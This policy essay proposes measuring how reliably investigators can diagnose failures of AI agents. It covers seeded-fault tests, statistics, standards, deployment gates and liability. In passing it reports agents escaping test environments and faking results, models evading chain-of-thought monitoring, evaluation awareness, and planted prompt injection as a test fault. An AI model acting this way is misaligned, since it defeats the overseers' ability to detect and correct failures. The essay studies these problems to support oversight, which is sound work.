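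AgentChaosBench comes closest to an isolation test for whole AI agents. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in five multi-agent applications, including one that writes database queries and one that screens job candidates. They used ten types of fault, from a slow tool to a guardrail that approves a request it should block. They collected 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones, removed every marker of the planted faults, and asked language models what had gone wrong and where.

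The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right type of fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with 9% for guessing. It named the right component in 31% of the runs that had a correct component to name, and got both type and component right in 22%. Accuracy varied widely by fault type. When a tool returned an error, the right answer was among the model's top three in 24 of 25 runs, but when a guardrail was bypassed, it was among them in only 1 of 25. A reader who doesn't know which requests the guardrail should have blocked can't tell a forged approval from a real one.

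### A definition with its conditions attached

No regulator or standards body has published a score for the investigability of AI systems. The score, test protocol and worked numbers below are a new combination of the methods in the table, and nobody has tried them together on a real product.

The score is the probability, over a stated set of failures, that a stated investigator with stated evidence and a stated budget names the right cause within an ambiguity group of at most k:

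I_k(F, V, E, B) = Σ w_f × P(c_f ∈ D and |D| ≤ k), summed over every failure f in F

F is the set of failures, V the investigator, E the evidence and B the budget. For each failure f, c_f is the true cause, D is the set of causes the investigator submits, and |D| is the number of causes in D. If several causes acted together, D has to contain all of them. The weights w_f sum to 1 and should reflect how often each failure occurs in use. With equal weights, the estimate is the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of failures.

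A larger k makes the test easier, partly because guesses are more likely to succeed. DeepSeek-v4-pro's success rate on AgentChaosBench rose from 24.8% to 34% when it could give three answers. But three guesses from a list of eleven would include the right answer 27% of the time, so someone who hadn't read the trace could achieve most of that 34%. A published score should therefore come with the success rate expected from guessing.

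The tester also has to decide how specific a cause must be. "The scaffold" should not count as one cause, because an engineer could not tell from it what to change.

The denominator should include every failure that somebody noticed, even if it left no usable record. Otherwise, a company that deletes its logs after a week would be scored only on the failures its customers report quickly. The US Department of Defense similarly refused to let manufacturers exclude faults that were merely impractical to test for.

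### A test with seeded failures

Five classes of failure cover most of the causes in the cases above, although they are not equally easy to plant:

| Class | Example in the projector assistant | Who can plant it | What a correct diagnosis names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The shop's "reserve" button places a binding order | A tester with a simulated shop | The button and what it does |
| Scaffold | The code drops the model's request for confirmation | Anyone with a working copy of the scaffold | The lost message |
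| Prompt injection | Hidden text on a shop's page orders a purchase | A tester with a simulated shop | The page and the text |
| Serving | A few servers run a faulty version of the software | The company that runs the model | The faulty servers or software |
| Training | Extra examples reward buying without asking | The developer | The batch of examples |

An outside tester could handle tool faults and prompt injections without the developer's help. Serving and training faults require that help, and training faults are the most expensive because each one needs a modified copy of the model. A test of a small company's agent might have to leave them out. The company should then report a score for the remaining classes, not for the agent as a whole.

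The test itself would run as follows:

1. The tester publishes the classes and the number of cases in each, but keeps the cases secret.
2. The tester plants each fault in a working copy of the product and lets the run continue to its end.
3. A separate recorder, which the investigators never see, confirms that the fault took effect. The tester repeats the task without the fault to confirm that the failure depends on it.
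4. The tester removes all evidence that would not exist when a real complaint arrived.
5. The investigators receive the complaint, the surviving evidence and a fixed budget. They submit up to k causes and the evidence for each.
6. Two graders compare each answer with a sealed key, without knowing who wrote it.

The run should continue after a fault is planted because an agent reacts to what has gone wrong. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) tests agents that search for documents over several rounds. It replaces a document or a search query in one round and lets the agent resume from the next. If the tester edited a finished trace instead, the later steps wouldn't follow from the fault, and an investigator could find the edit by looking for the mismatch. Before the test, the tester should also check that a simple word classifier can't pick out the planted faults, because one did in every run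 of an earlier benchmark.

The tester also needs the separate recorder to prove that a fault occurred when the product's own log doesn't show it. Zhang and colleagues checked that each fault left its expected signal in the trace, and repaired the injection where it did not. That is sensible for comparing diagnosticians, but in scoring a product it would remove exactly the failures that the product's logs cannot reveal. Those failures should stay in the test and probably count as misses.

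The same fault can leave different evidence from one run to the next. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) planted faults in 1,191 runs of agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings. One fault made a booking tool report that it had changed a flight when it had not. An agent might reread the booking before telling the customer, afterwards, or never. Across all the faults, an agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point in 44 runs. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and after it in 27.

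These two groups need different diagnoses. If the agent already had the contrary evidence, a complete answer should include its failure to act on that evidence. If the evidence came later, the faulty tool may fully explain the first mistake. The tester therefore needs an answer key for each run. People should check the key, because He and colleagues found that automated analysis could tell whether an agent had relied on a fault but did not reliably find the step where the reliance began.

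Step 4 determines whose investigability the test measures. If the assistant's operator deletes logs after 30 days and the typical complaint arrives after 45, the investigators should get no logs, even though the tester has them. If the operator runs OpenTelemetry with its default settings, the investigators should get tool names and times but no text. The tester could prepare one package for an investigator inside the company and another for an outsider, and publish both scores. The gap between the scores would show a regulator how much diagnosis depends on the company's cooperation.

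All investigators should also get the same answer to the same query. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for cloud software, achieves this for 754 verified faults of 57 types. It stores everything the diagnostic tools could have shown at the time of the fault and answers queries from this snapshot. Investigators can choose which queries to make, and in what order, without changing the evidence. The method would work for an AI system's logs and tool records, but an investigator who wants to rerun the model needs the model itself.

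The budget should cover both time and money, because the amounts vary widely. Running DeepSeek-v4-pro on compact versions of all 275 AgentChaosBench traces cost $1.91, while METR's analysis of OpenAI's agents cost about $300 per transcript. Spending more does not always help, since giving DeepSeek the full traces raised the cost to $16.45 but left its accuracy about the same. Human investigators are far more expensive. One person working two days per case would need about six months for 60 cases.

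### Grading the explanation

An investigator can name the right cause for poor reasons. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 attempts by AI agents to diagnose faults in cloud software and found that agents that located a fault correctly often gave an incomplete account of how it had spread, especially between services. Similarly, eleven models tested on *Cloud-OpsBench* could identify the faulty component and the type of fault without completing the chain of evidence that supported the answer.

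Graders could give each diagnosis two marks, one for the cause and one for the evidence. The first mark would produce the score, and the second would expose lucky guesses and show how many of the correct answers a court could rely on. *Cloud-OpsBench* accepts alternative bundles of evidence for the same diagnosis, and graders of AI failures should too. For example, one investigator might prove that the scaffold lost a confirmation request by finding the request in the model's output, and another by replaying the scaffold's code.

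The test also needs control cases in which nothing was wrong. For example, the manager might have authorized the projector and forgotten about it. In AgentChaosBench, the smallest model recognized only one of the 25 clean runs as clean, while a larger one recognized 24. An investigator who always blames something may score well on seeded failures but be useless to a company that has to decide which complaints are justified.

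Repeated diagnoses can also disagree. When Zhang and colleagues reran DeepSeek on the same traces, its first answer changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy moved by less than a percentage point. Overall accuracy can therefore be stable even when individual diagnoses are unreliable. If AI investigators take part, the tester should run each one several times on every case and report how often its answers agree.

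### What 60 cases can show

Suppose the tester plants 12 faults in each of the five classes and the investigators, limited to one answer each (k = 1), find 45 of the 60 causes, for a score of 75%. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. If a rule required a score of at least 70%, this result would not safely meet it, because a true rate of 65% could produce the same count.

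The rule's strictness depends on how it treats this uncertainty. If only the observed score had to reach 70%, 42 correct diagnoses would be enough, and a system with a true rate of 65% would pass about one time in four. If the whole interval had to lie above 70%, the investigators would need 49 correct diagnoses, and a system with a true rate of 75%, which should pass, would do so only about 15% of the time. In the electronics standards, the chance of passing a system that should fail is the consumer's risk, and the chance of failing one that should pass is the producer's risk. Planting more faults can reduce both, but with an observed rate of 75%, it takes roughly 324 cases for the whole interval to lie above 70%.

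High scores take fewer cases to establish if there are no misses. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%, a developer needs 29 cases without a miss, because a system with a true rate of exactly 90% would have no misses in 29 cases with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With one miss, the developer needs 46 cases in total, and with two, 61.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent draws from the set of failures. Twelve injections that differ only in the shop's name are closer to one case than twelve, because an investigator who recognizes the first will recognize the rest. The tester should limit how many cases share a template.

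As with electronic equipment, the total also hides differences between classes. The 45 correct diagnoses might consist of all 12 tool faults, 11 scaffold faults, 10 injections, seven serving faults and five training faults. If tool faults made up half of all failures in use, scaffold faults a fifth and the other classes a tenth each, the weighted score would be 87% instead of 75%, even though only 42% of training faults were diagnosed correctly. However, 12 cases are too few to measure a single class precisely, since the interval for five out of 12 runs from 19% to 68%. A regulator concerned with a particular class would need more cases in it.

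### Checklists, weakest components and diagnosis rates

A diagnosis rate is expensive, so regulators and buyers will look for something cheaper to calculate from the properties of the system. They could average the components on a weighted checklist, or take the weakest one. Consider two invented assistants, with each component rated from 0 to 100:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Log completeness | 90 | 70 |
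| Trace fidelity | 90 | 70 |
| Reproducibility | 90 | 70 |
| Interpretability tools | 10 | 70 |
| Checklist with equal weights | 70 | 70 |
| Weakest component | 10 | 70 |
| Causes found in the test | 45 of 60 (75%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |

The two assistants score the same on the checklist, and B scores much higher when each is rated by its weakest component, but the investigators do better with A. This can happen because one component can make up for another. An investigator with complete logs and a working replay can find a lost message or an injected instruction without looking inside the model. The investigators could have done better with B if most of the planted faults had been in training.

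A checklist's weakness is that its score depends on the choice of weights. On the Department of Defense's version, different weights could move the same design from 55 to 95. Using the lowest component score as the overall score avoids weights and suits components that nothing else can replace. If nobody recorded which checkpoint ran, for example, even excellent replay software may reproduce the wrong model. But applying this rule to all four components would give almost every current system a low score because interpretability tools are still poor, and developers couldn't raise their scores by improving their logs.

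An assessor can also argue the case in writing instead of giving a score. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalog from a German research institute, takes this approach. For auditability, the developer sets criteria based on the application's risks and documents how it meets them. A system that falls short doesn't automatically fail, because the assessor weighs the shortfall with the other remaining risks and judges them negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. This allows for trade-offs, such as the one between detailed logs and data protection, but two assessors may reach different verdicts, and a buyer can't easily compare two products.

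The diagnosis rate should be the headline figure because it is the only one of these measures that shows how well a system's failures can be diagnosed. The component ratings are still useful, because a developer who learns only that investigators found 55% of causes doesn't know what to repair. A checklist can also screen systems before the investigation, since there is little point in paying investigators to examine a system that keeps no logs.

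### Why the components cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the components can produce a number that looks rigorous but isn't a share of anything. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and about 93% of its transcripts were free of known alterations. The product, 0.90 × 0.93, is roughly 84%.

The 90% is a share of activity, while the 93% is a share of transcripts. If each altered transcript contained one false entry in a thousand, false entries would make up about 0.007% of the captured activity, and the share of activity both captured and genuine would still be about 90%. That share would be 84% only if every entry in the altered transcripts were false and all transcripts were equally long. Neither percentage reflects how important the missing or false entries were. Altering one command could do more to conceal the cause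 of an attack than losing a thousand status messages.

Probabilities can be multiplied when they refer to the same failures and each is conditional on the one before. In the 60-case test, suppose that the deciding record survived in 50 cases, and the investigators found the cause in 45 of those but in none of the other ten. The survival rate is 50/60, or 83%, the diagnosis rate given survival is 45/50, or 90%, and their product is the original 75%. From the two rates, the developer can see that better diagnostic tools could recover at most five more causes, while better record-keeping could recover up to ten.

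### What could be standardized now

Standardization is furthest along for log fields, through ISO/IEC 24970 and its European companion, the draft EN 18229-1. According to VDE, Germany's association for electrical engineering, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as new users or a new environment. An investigator has to make the same distinction early on. The draft also specifies what the instructions for use must contain, which could let buyers learn what a system records before they need the records. For agents, a standard should add fields for the origin of each passage of text and the state of the outside world before and after each tool call, which OpenTelemetry's conventions lack.

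Version records need no further research. In the 2021 German edition of their catalog, Poretschkin and colleagues already asked for versioned weights, exact software package versions and a record of which data trained the current model. They also wanted developers to save random seeds or, where reproducibility required it, the model's intermediate results. A modern version of these requirements would add the system prompt, the scaffold and the serving software, and give each combination a fingerprint that appears in every trace.

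A retention standard could set a minimum period for ordinary logs and a longer one that starts when somebody reports an incident. The length of the ordinary period is a policy choice, but all operators should state it in the same way. A buyer should be able to see how long the operator keeps the traces and how long it can still run the system version that produced them.

Even without an agreed test, a common reporting format would let readers compare scores, or at least see when they can't. A percentage alone, such as "75%", should not count as a result. A complete entry might read: "45 of 60 causes found at k = 1; 12 cases in each of five classes; two outside investigators with the evidence available to a customer; 16 hours per case; 13 of 15 control cases cleared." It would also give the date, the fingerprint of the version tested, and the number of causes that guessing would have found.

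A draft standard may already offer a framework for such rules. OIML's *International Standards on AI*, a page from the international organization for legal metrology, lists ISO/IEC 42007, a draft on how to develop conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. National standards bodies could comment on it until November 3, 2026. A scheme built on that framework could specify who plants the faults and who pays the investigators. This is unlikely to be quick. DIN opened its project on the logging standard in October 2024 and had still not finished the standard in June 2026.

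### What is not ready

Nobody can yet write a standard set of failures, because nobody knows how often each kind occurs. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) lists 34 fault types in four parts of an agent's architecture and checks them with 145 practitioners. The list is a useful start, but it contains no failure rates that a tester could use as weights. The paper also found that faults often spread from one component to another, so a test with one fault per component would be too simple. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These would make good templates for test cases, but they are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong, because they came to light for being alarming.

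Existing tools also can't plant every fault that occurs. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared the failures described in 160 papers and code repositories with those that fault injection tools could simulate. One study it cites attributed 65% of the failures specific to deep learning jobs to GPUs running out of memory, yet none of the infrastructure tools compared could simulate this. Most tools put one fault into one layer of the system, but real faults can affect several layers at once. Simulated hardware faults may also differ from the physical processes they imitate. The survey predates most work on agents. AgentChaosBench has since filled part of the gap, but none of its ten fault types occur in training.

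Interpretability tools are too unsettled for a standard to prescribe one. Tools that helped auditors find planted objectives did not improve predictions about natural behavior, and some made auditors perform worse. A standard could require the developer to let investigators run the model and read its activations, and leave the choice of tool to the investigators.

The investigator's skill is the hardest part to hold constant. *Beyond Fault Localization* also presents DiagGuard, a prototype that guards AI agents against common diagnostic mistakes. It raised the share of faults located correctly by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all fourteen configurations tested, without changing the systems being diagnosed. A company could therefore raise its score considerably by hiring a better investigator.

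A fixed open-weight model would at least be a repeatable investigator. The smaller models in AgentChaosBench, which Zhang and colleagues ran on their own computers, give the same answers each time. But they named the right type of fault in fewer than one run in five, and any fixed model soon falls behind what real investigators use. It might be better to have every panel of investigators diagnose the same reference system as well as the product, so that readers can compare the two scores. If a panel finds 75% of causes in the product, a score of 80% on the reference system would suggest that the product is slightly harder to diagnose than the reference, while a score of 50% would suggest that it is much easier.

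### Known test faults and new versions

Once a score affects sales, developers will prepare for the test. A developer who knows the test cases can add a log entry for each of them, or train an AI investigator on the answers. This would make those faults easier to diagnose, but not other failures. Regulators' additions to the Boeing 737's recorder list similarly covered the last failure. Zhang and colleagues plan to release their benchmark in full, which is right for research but would make it unsuitable as a test that products have to pass.

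The older electronics procedure offers a partial remedy, since it drew each demonstration at random from a pool at least four times as large. A tester could publish old cases so that developers know what to expect, and use new ones for the score. Including some old cases in the test would show whether a developer had prepared for them. If investigators found 28 of 30 old causes but 17 of 30 new ones, the total would again be 45 of 60, and the 57% on new cases would be the better estimate.

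Developers can also change the product for the test. A company might turn on full text logging, then turn it off for customers, who would rather not pay for the storage. The tester should get the product the way a customer does, with its default settings, and later compare the logs of a few ordinary runs with those from the test.

Developers should be encouraged to prepare for the test in ways that also help with real incidents. If a developer adds a heartbeat to its recorder or logs the origin of every passage of text, investigators will find more causes in both. Test cases the developer has not seen distinguish these improvements from coaching, because only a general improvement helps with unfamiliar faults.

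A score applies only to the version that the investigators examined. A new checkpoint may write shorter reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did, and a change to the scaffold can accidentally remove a log entry. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance how often to review such properties, which events trigger an extra review (such as retraining), and how large a deviation requires correction. For investigability, a new checkpoint or a change in logging or retention should trigger a new test, while a change to one tool might require rerunning only the test cases that involve it.

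Small tests, however, are bad at detecting a decline. A tester needs about 150 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 75% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Planting the same faults in both versions would reduce that number, because differences between cases would cancel out, but it would also give the developer time to learn the faults. A company that updates its model every month could not afford a full test each time, but it could run a small set of secret cases after every update to catch a sudden collapse, and a full test once or twice a year.

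AI investigators may also improve, which could raise next year's score even if the product stays the same. Testers could separate this effect from changes in the product by storing the evidence from each test, as *Cloud-OpsBench* does with its snapshots, and having the new investigators diagnose the old cases too. The stored evidence would have to stay as secret as the answers, or it would become training material for the next generation of investigators.

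## What a deployment gate would exclude, and the objections to it

A regulator that trusted an investigability score could forbid the sale of any AI system that scored below a minimum. No major developer appears to apply such a rule to its own models. As of late 2026, developers decide whether to release a model mainly by assessing how dangerous it could be and whether their safeguards would contain it.

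### Release decisions and proposed laws

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that a model and its safeguards need a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI tests monitorability during training and before release, and may halt training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient. When a safeguard fails, the company investigates even if nobody was harmed.

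None of the three OpenAI documents discussed here requires the company to show in advance that anyone could explain a failure. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, makes release depend on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and mentions finding a root cause only as a step after an incident. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) comes closer, because its guidelines for safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) include a section on investigating incidents. At that time, OpenAI still called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can also reject the recommendations of its internal safety group.

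The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), relies on published arguments about catastrophic risk instead of fixed safety levels. The part most relevant to investigability is a plan called "eyes on everything", under which Anthropic would keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems. The plan is tied to a threshold at which AI dramatically accelerates AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold, judging by what it expects from future models. The logs would help explain failures inside Anthropic, but not a purchase made by a customer's assistant.

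Google DeepMind is one of nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The September 2025 version of its framework calls for a review of the safety case before the release of a model that reaches a threshold, and this review is also a test of risk.

Developers can hold a model back without any score. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

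On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed safety standards that would require all leading developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but OpenAI has specified neither the threshold nor the evidence needed to pass. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems harsh for a first draft, but a check can't exclude any model without a pass mark.

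US proposals differ on whether an evaluator could block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares two from June. OpenAI's would require developers to submit their models to a federal evaluator, but the evaluator could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since outlined legislation that includes audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Transformer reported on December 4, in "The strongest AI bills yet", that the three major proposals in Congress would all let the government block dangerous models. None is law. Evaluators inside a company would make failures easier to investigate, but a model could still pass a safety test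 and leave no usable record when it failed.

### Systems that a strict gate would exclude

Suppose a regulator required outside investigators, with only the evidence a customer could obtain, to find the cause of at least 70% of seeded failures. At least seven kinds of system would have trouble:

| Kind of system | Component most likely to fail | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models run by others | Log completeness | The operator keeps traces and a fingerprint of the weights |
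| Services with zero data retention | Log completeness | The customer keeps the trace |
| Private clouds that keep no user data | Log completeness | The user's device keeps the trace |
| Models that reason without text | Trace fidelity | Replays with one thing changed, and better interpretability tools |
| Products built on another firm's changing model | Reproducibility | Fixed versions that investigators can still run after retirement |
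| Large groups of agents | Log completeness | A single recorded channel for all messages |
| Systems that learn in use | Reproducibility | Regular snapshots and a log of every update |

The developer of an open-weight model can't log what strangers do with it, so a gate that applied to the developer would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argues that safety policy should not become such a ban. A gate could apply to the operator instead. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* already proposes that governments require each hosting service, and each organization that offers a model to users, to secure the systems it controls. Logging duties could be divided the same way. With good logs, open-weight systems might even score higher than closed ones, because any investigator can load the exact weights. But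 no regulator could realistically check a model that somebody runs on a home laptop.

Under zero data retention, a provider stores neither the customer's requests nor the model's answers. Suppose investigators find the cause of 75% of failures for ordinary customers but only 10% for zero-retention customers, who account for 30% of all failures. The overall rate is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 56%, so one optional setting could keep the whole product from being deployed. A regulator should therefore score each configuration separately.

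Zero-retention customers can keep their own traces, although they may lack the raw reasoning text. In 2025, OpenAI began returning encrypted reasoning to these customers so that the model could continue from it later. If OpenAI agreed to decrypt this text after an incident, the customer would already hold the missing evidence. Retention also affects a provider's own safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had completed an internal report on how new retention policies could improve those safeguards.

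A system can be easy to investigate in one respect and hard in another. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple designed it to delete the user's data after answering and to prevent even Apple's own administrators from reading that data. But Apple publishes the servers' software in a tamper-evident public log, and the phone sends data only to servers that can prove they run a listed version. An investigator might therefore have no record of a conversation but still know exactly which software handled it. Few services that keep long logs can offer that. The phone could supply the missing record by storing the request, the answer and the server's proof.

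Models that reason without text, as GPT-6 Astra can on some hard math problems, are harder to repair. OpenAI's framework places the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring in the second of three tiers for loss of control, though it calls these tiers exploratory. A gate that set a minimum for every component of the score would probably exclude a model that reasons without text. A gate that counted correct diagnoses might not, because an investigator could still expose a hidden instruction by deleting it and rerunning the task, though causes in training would be much harder to find.

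If a product is built on another company's model, replaying its failures requires that company to keep old versions. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a replay possible in principle, but the customer also needs a right to request it, and somebody has to preserve the serving software. Keeping an old version available only to investigators would take far less hardware than serving it to the public.

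Large groups of agents strain the logs and make investigations expensive. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack cost about $300 per transcript. At that rate, reading one transcript from each agent would cost about $3 million. If all messages passed through one channel that recorded their authors and times, investigators could trace a mistake back through the group and read only the transcripts involved.

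A system that learns in use may no longer exist in the form that failed. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations is a mild case, since a provider can save the stored notes with each trace. Weights that change during use are harder to recover. If the provider saves the system's full state every Sunday and logs each later update in order, an investigator can rebuild Thursday's version by applying four days of updates to Sunday's snapshot. This works only if the updates produce the same result the second time, so the training software has to be deterministic. The logged updates may also contain other users' data.

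### Privacy and security

Keeping an agent's traces puts any passwords, medical questions and company secrets in them at risk of theft. Courts can also demand the traces. In 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

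Sealed logs reduce this risk. The operator encrypts each trace and divides the key so that nobody can open the trace alone. Shamir's secret sharing (1979) can do this with a straight line. If the key is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is y = 7 + 3x. The user receives the point (1, 10), the operator (2, 13) and an independent body (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and the key is its value at x = 0. Someone with only one point learns nothing about the key, because some line connects that point to every possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime. Once the holders delete their shares, every copy of the trace is unreadable.

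Sealing old runs would prevent a company from searching them for failures, which is how Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins. A company might therefore leave its internal test runs open to its own staff and seal customers' traces. Sealing also doesn't stop a court from ordering two holders to combine their shares.

Deleting traces quickly protects them from court orders as well as theft, but investigators can use a trace only if the complaint arrives before it is deleted. An operator could measure how long people take to complain and keep traces long enough to cover nine in ten complaints. It might need to keep traces of purchases for 100 days, so that customers have time to see a quarterly statement, while a week might be enough for ordinary chat.

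### Cost and small firms

A 60-case test with two days' work per case would cost $120,000, assuming $1,000 a day. That is 12% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 million a year and about 0.01% for one that takes in $1 billion. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. She argues that whether such rules protect newcomers or established firms depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

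Large developers generally propose to exempt small ones. Lehane wants federal requirements to cover only the few companies at the frontier, and Anthropic's policy asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Exempting small developers makes sense for catastrophic risks, which come mostly from the most capable models, but it makes less sense for investigability, because a ten-person firm can sell an assistant that empties its customers' accounts.

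Tiers should therefore depend on what a system can do. An assistant that only compiles shortlists might need just a statement of what it logs, one that spends money might need a basic inspection, and one that controls medical or industrial equipment might need the full test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's vice president of research told reporters the company already varies its internal requirements with the level of risk.

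Sharing results would help too. If the model's developer tested the 24 serving and training faults once for all its customers, a small firm would have to test only the other 36 cases, at a cost of $72,000. That is still a lot for a small firm, so the full test should be run rarely.

### Records as evidence against their owner

A complete trace may be the best evidence against the company that kept it. If the office manager sues over the projector, a log showing that the assistant skipped its confirmation step proves her case. Without that log, the company can suggest that she approved the purchase and forgot. Unless something offsets this risk, a careful lawyer might advise the company to record as little as the law allows.

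The safe harbors that GovAI recommends are one possible counterweight. Khan, however, argues that liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbor, gives other obligations force. The two views are compatible if the protection covers the company's analysis of the failure but not the failure itself. US aviation law similarly bars the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages but allows the facts that its investigators gathered.

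A safe harbor for AI companies could likewise keep an engineer's frank account of a mistake out of court while leaving the trace available to the person harmed. It could also lapse if the company didn't carry out its repairs. GovAI separately recommends that developers make plans to fix failures and that someone check whether they carry them out.

### Dangerous but diagnosable, safe but opaque

Investigability is a poor substitute for safety, since being able to explain a disaster afterward doesn't make it acceptable to deploy an agent that can cause one. An investigability gate should therefore supplement safety tests, and an agent that fails a safety test should never be approved because of a high investigability score.

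The opposite case is harder. A strict gate could exclude a reliable system because investigators can't explain its rare failures, and leave people with a worse system whose failures are easier to diagnose. Whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly diagnosis leads to repairs.

Suppose an opaque system causes 10 failures a month and never improves. A diagnosable one causes 20 in its first month, but repairs reduce the number by 20% each month. By the fifth month the diagnosable system causes only about eight failures a month, but its total stays higher until the ninth month, when it reaches about 87 against the opaque system's 90. If its maker replaces it after six months, it will have caused about 74 failures against 60, and a gate that excluded the opaque system will have done harm unless the repairs carry over to the next version.

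This objection has more force for AI models than for aircraft, because models are often replaced quickly. It is weaker for scaffolds and logging systems, which can outlast several models. It also depends on knowing the opaque system's failure rate, which is hard to establish for rare failures that leave no record.

### Training for the score

If sales depended on a score, developers might train models to write reasoning that pleases investigators. A score based on how clear the reasoning looks would reward this. The rate of correct diagnoses would be less vulnerable, because a clear but false explanation would lead investigators to the wrong cause and lower the score.

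Hidden test cases guard against coaching, but they do not help if the model recognizes a test and behaves differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its safety argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic's scaling policy warns that, at the threshold for automated research, AI systems might manipulate much of the evidence about their safety. To check whether a model behaves differently under test, a tester could plant some harmless faults in ordinary use, with the customers' consent, and compare the results with those from the laboratory.

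### Alternatives to a hard gate

A regulator has softer options than a ban. They would treat a shopping assistant that scores 55% as follows:

| Rule | Effect on the assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate at 70% | Its maker can't sell it | A few lucky or unlucky cases may decide the result |
| Tiered limits | It may compile shortlists but must ask before it pays | Users may approve payments without reading the details |
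| Disclosure | Its maker sells it and publishes the score | Buyers may ignore the score, and bystanders have no choice |
| Presumption of fault | Its maker sells it but must disprove fault when records are missing | It works only after harm, and only if the maker can pay |

A voluntary gate would probably not survive competition. Anthropic's scaling policy says that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For that reason, Anthropic no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations unless other developers do too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. A hard gate therefore needs to be required by law, and it needs an evaluator with enough staff to reach decisions on time.

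Tiered limits suit an uncertain score better than a hard gate does. If investigators find 33 of 60 causes, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 67%. A misjudged score can shut the maker out of its market under a hard gate, whereas under tiers the maker loses one feature until the next test. Aviation regulators already do something similar when they let an aircraft with one broken recorder fly for a few days. For AI agents, the limit could be a spending cap, a ban on deleting files or a maximum number of agents in a group.

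Khan considers transparency the part of OpenAI's blueprint that lawmakers could set up fastest, because templates already exist. She warns that companies could hide almost anything under broad exceptions for security and trade secrets. She proposes specifying what companies must disclose and when, and giving a regulator an unredacted copy. Companies that publish an investigability score would also have to publish its test conditions.

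A presumption of fault targets missing records directly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, includes a version of this. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But a company has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so one that never kept a log may have nothing to disclose. The directive also compensates individuals only for injury, property damage and lost data, so it would not cover the office's unwanted projector. US courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to a party, but only if that party should have kept them and destroyed them on purpose.

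To close that gap, a law could list the records an operator must keep and extend the presumption to any that are missing, whatever the reason. The operator would then gain nothing by logging less. This would work badly when a small firm can't pay damages or when money can't repair the harm.

A hard gate is easiest to justify in those cases, and it need not begin with a score. A regulator could refuse to approve any agent that takes irreversible actions unless its operator keeps the full trace, the exact version and the source of every passage the model received. An inspector can check for these records in a few ordinary runs, without the statistical uncertainty of a 60-case test. A minimum diagnosis rate should wait until testers have published enough results to show what good systems achieve, because nobody yet knows whether a 70% minimum would exclude a few carelessly built products or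 nearly all products.
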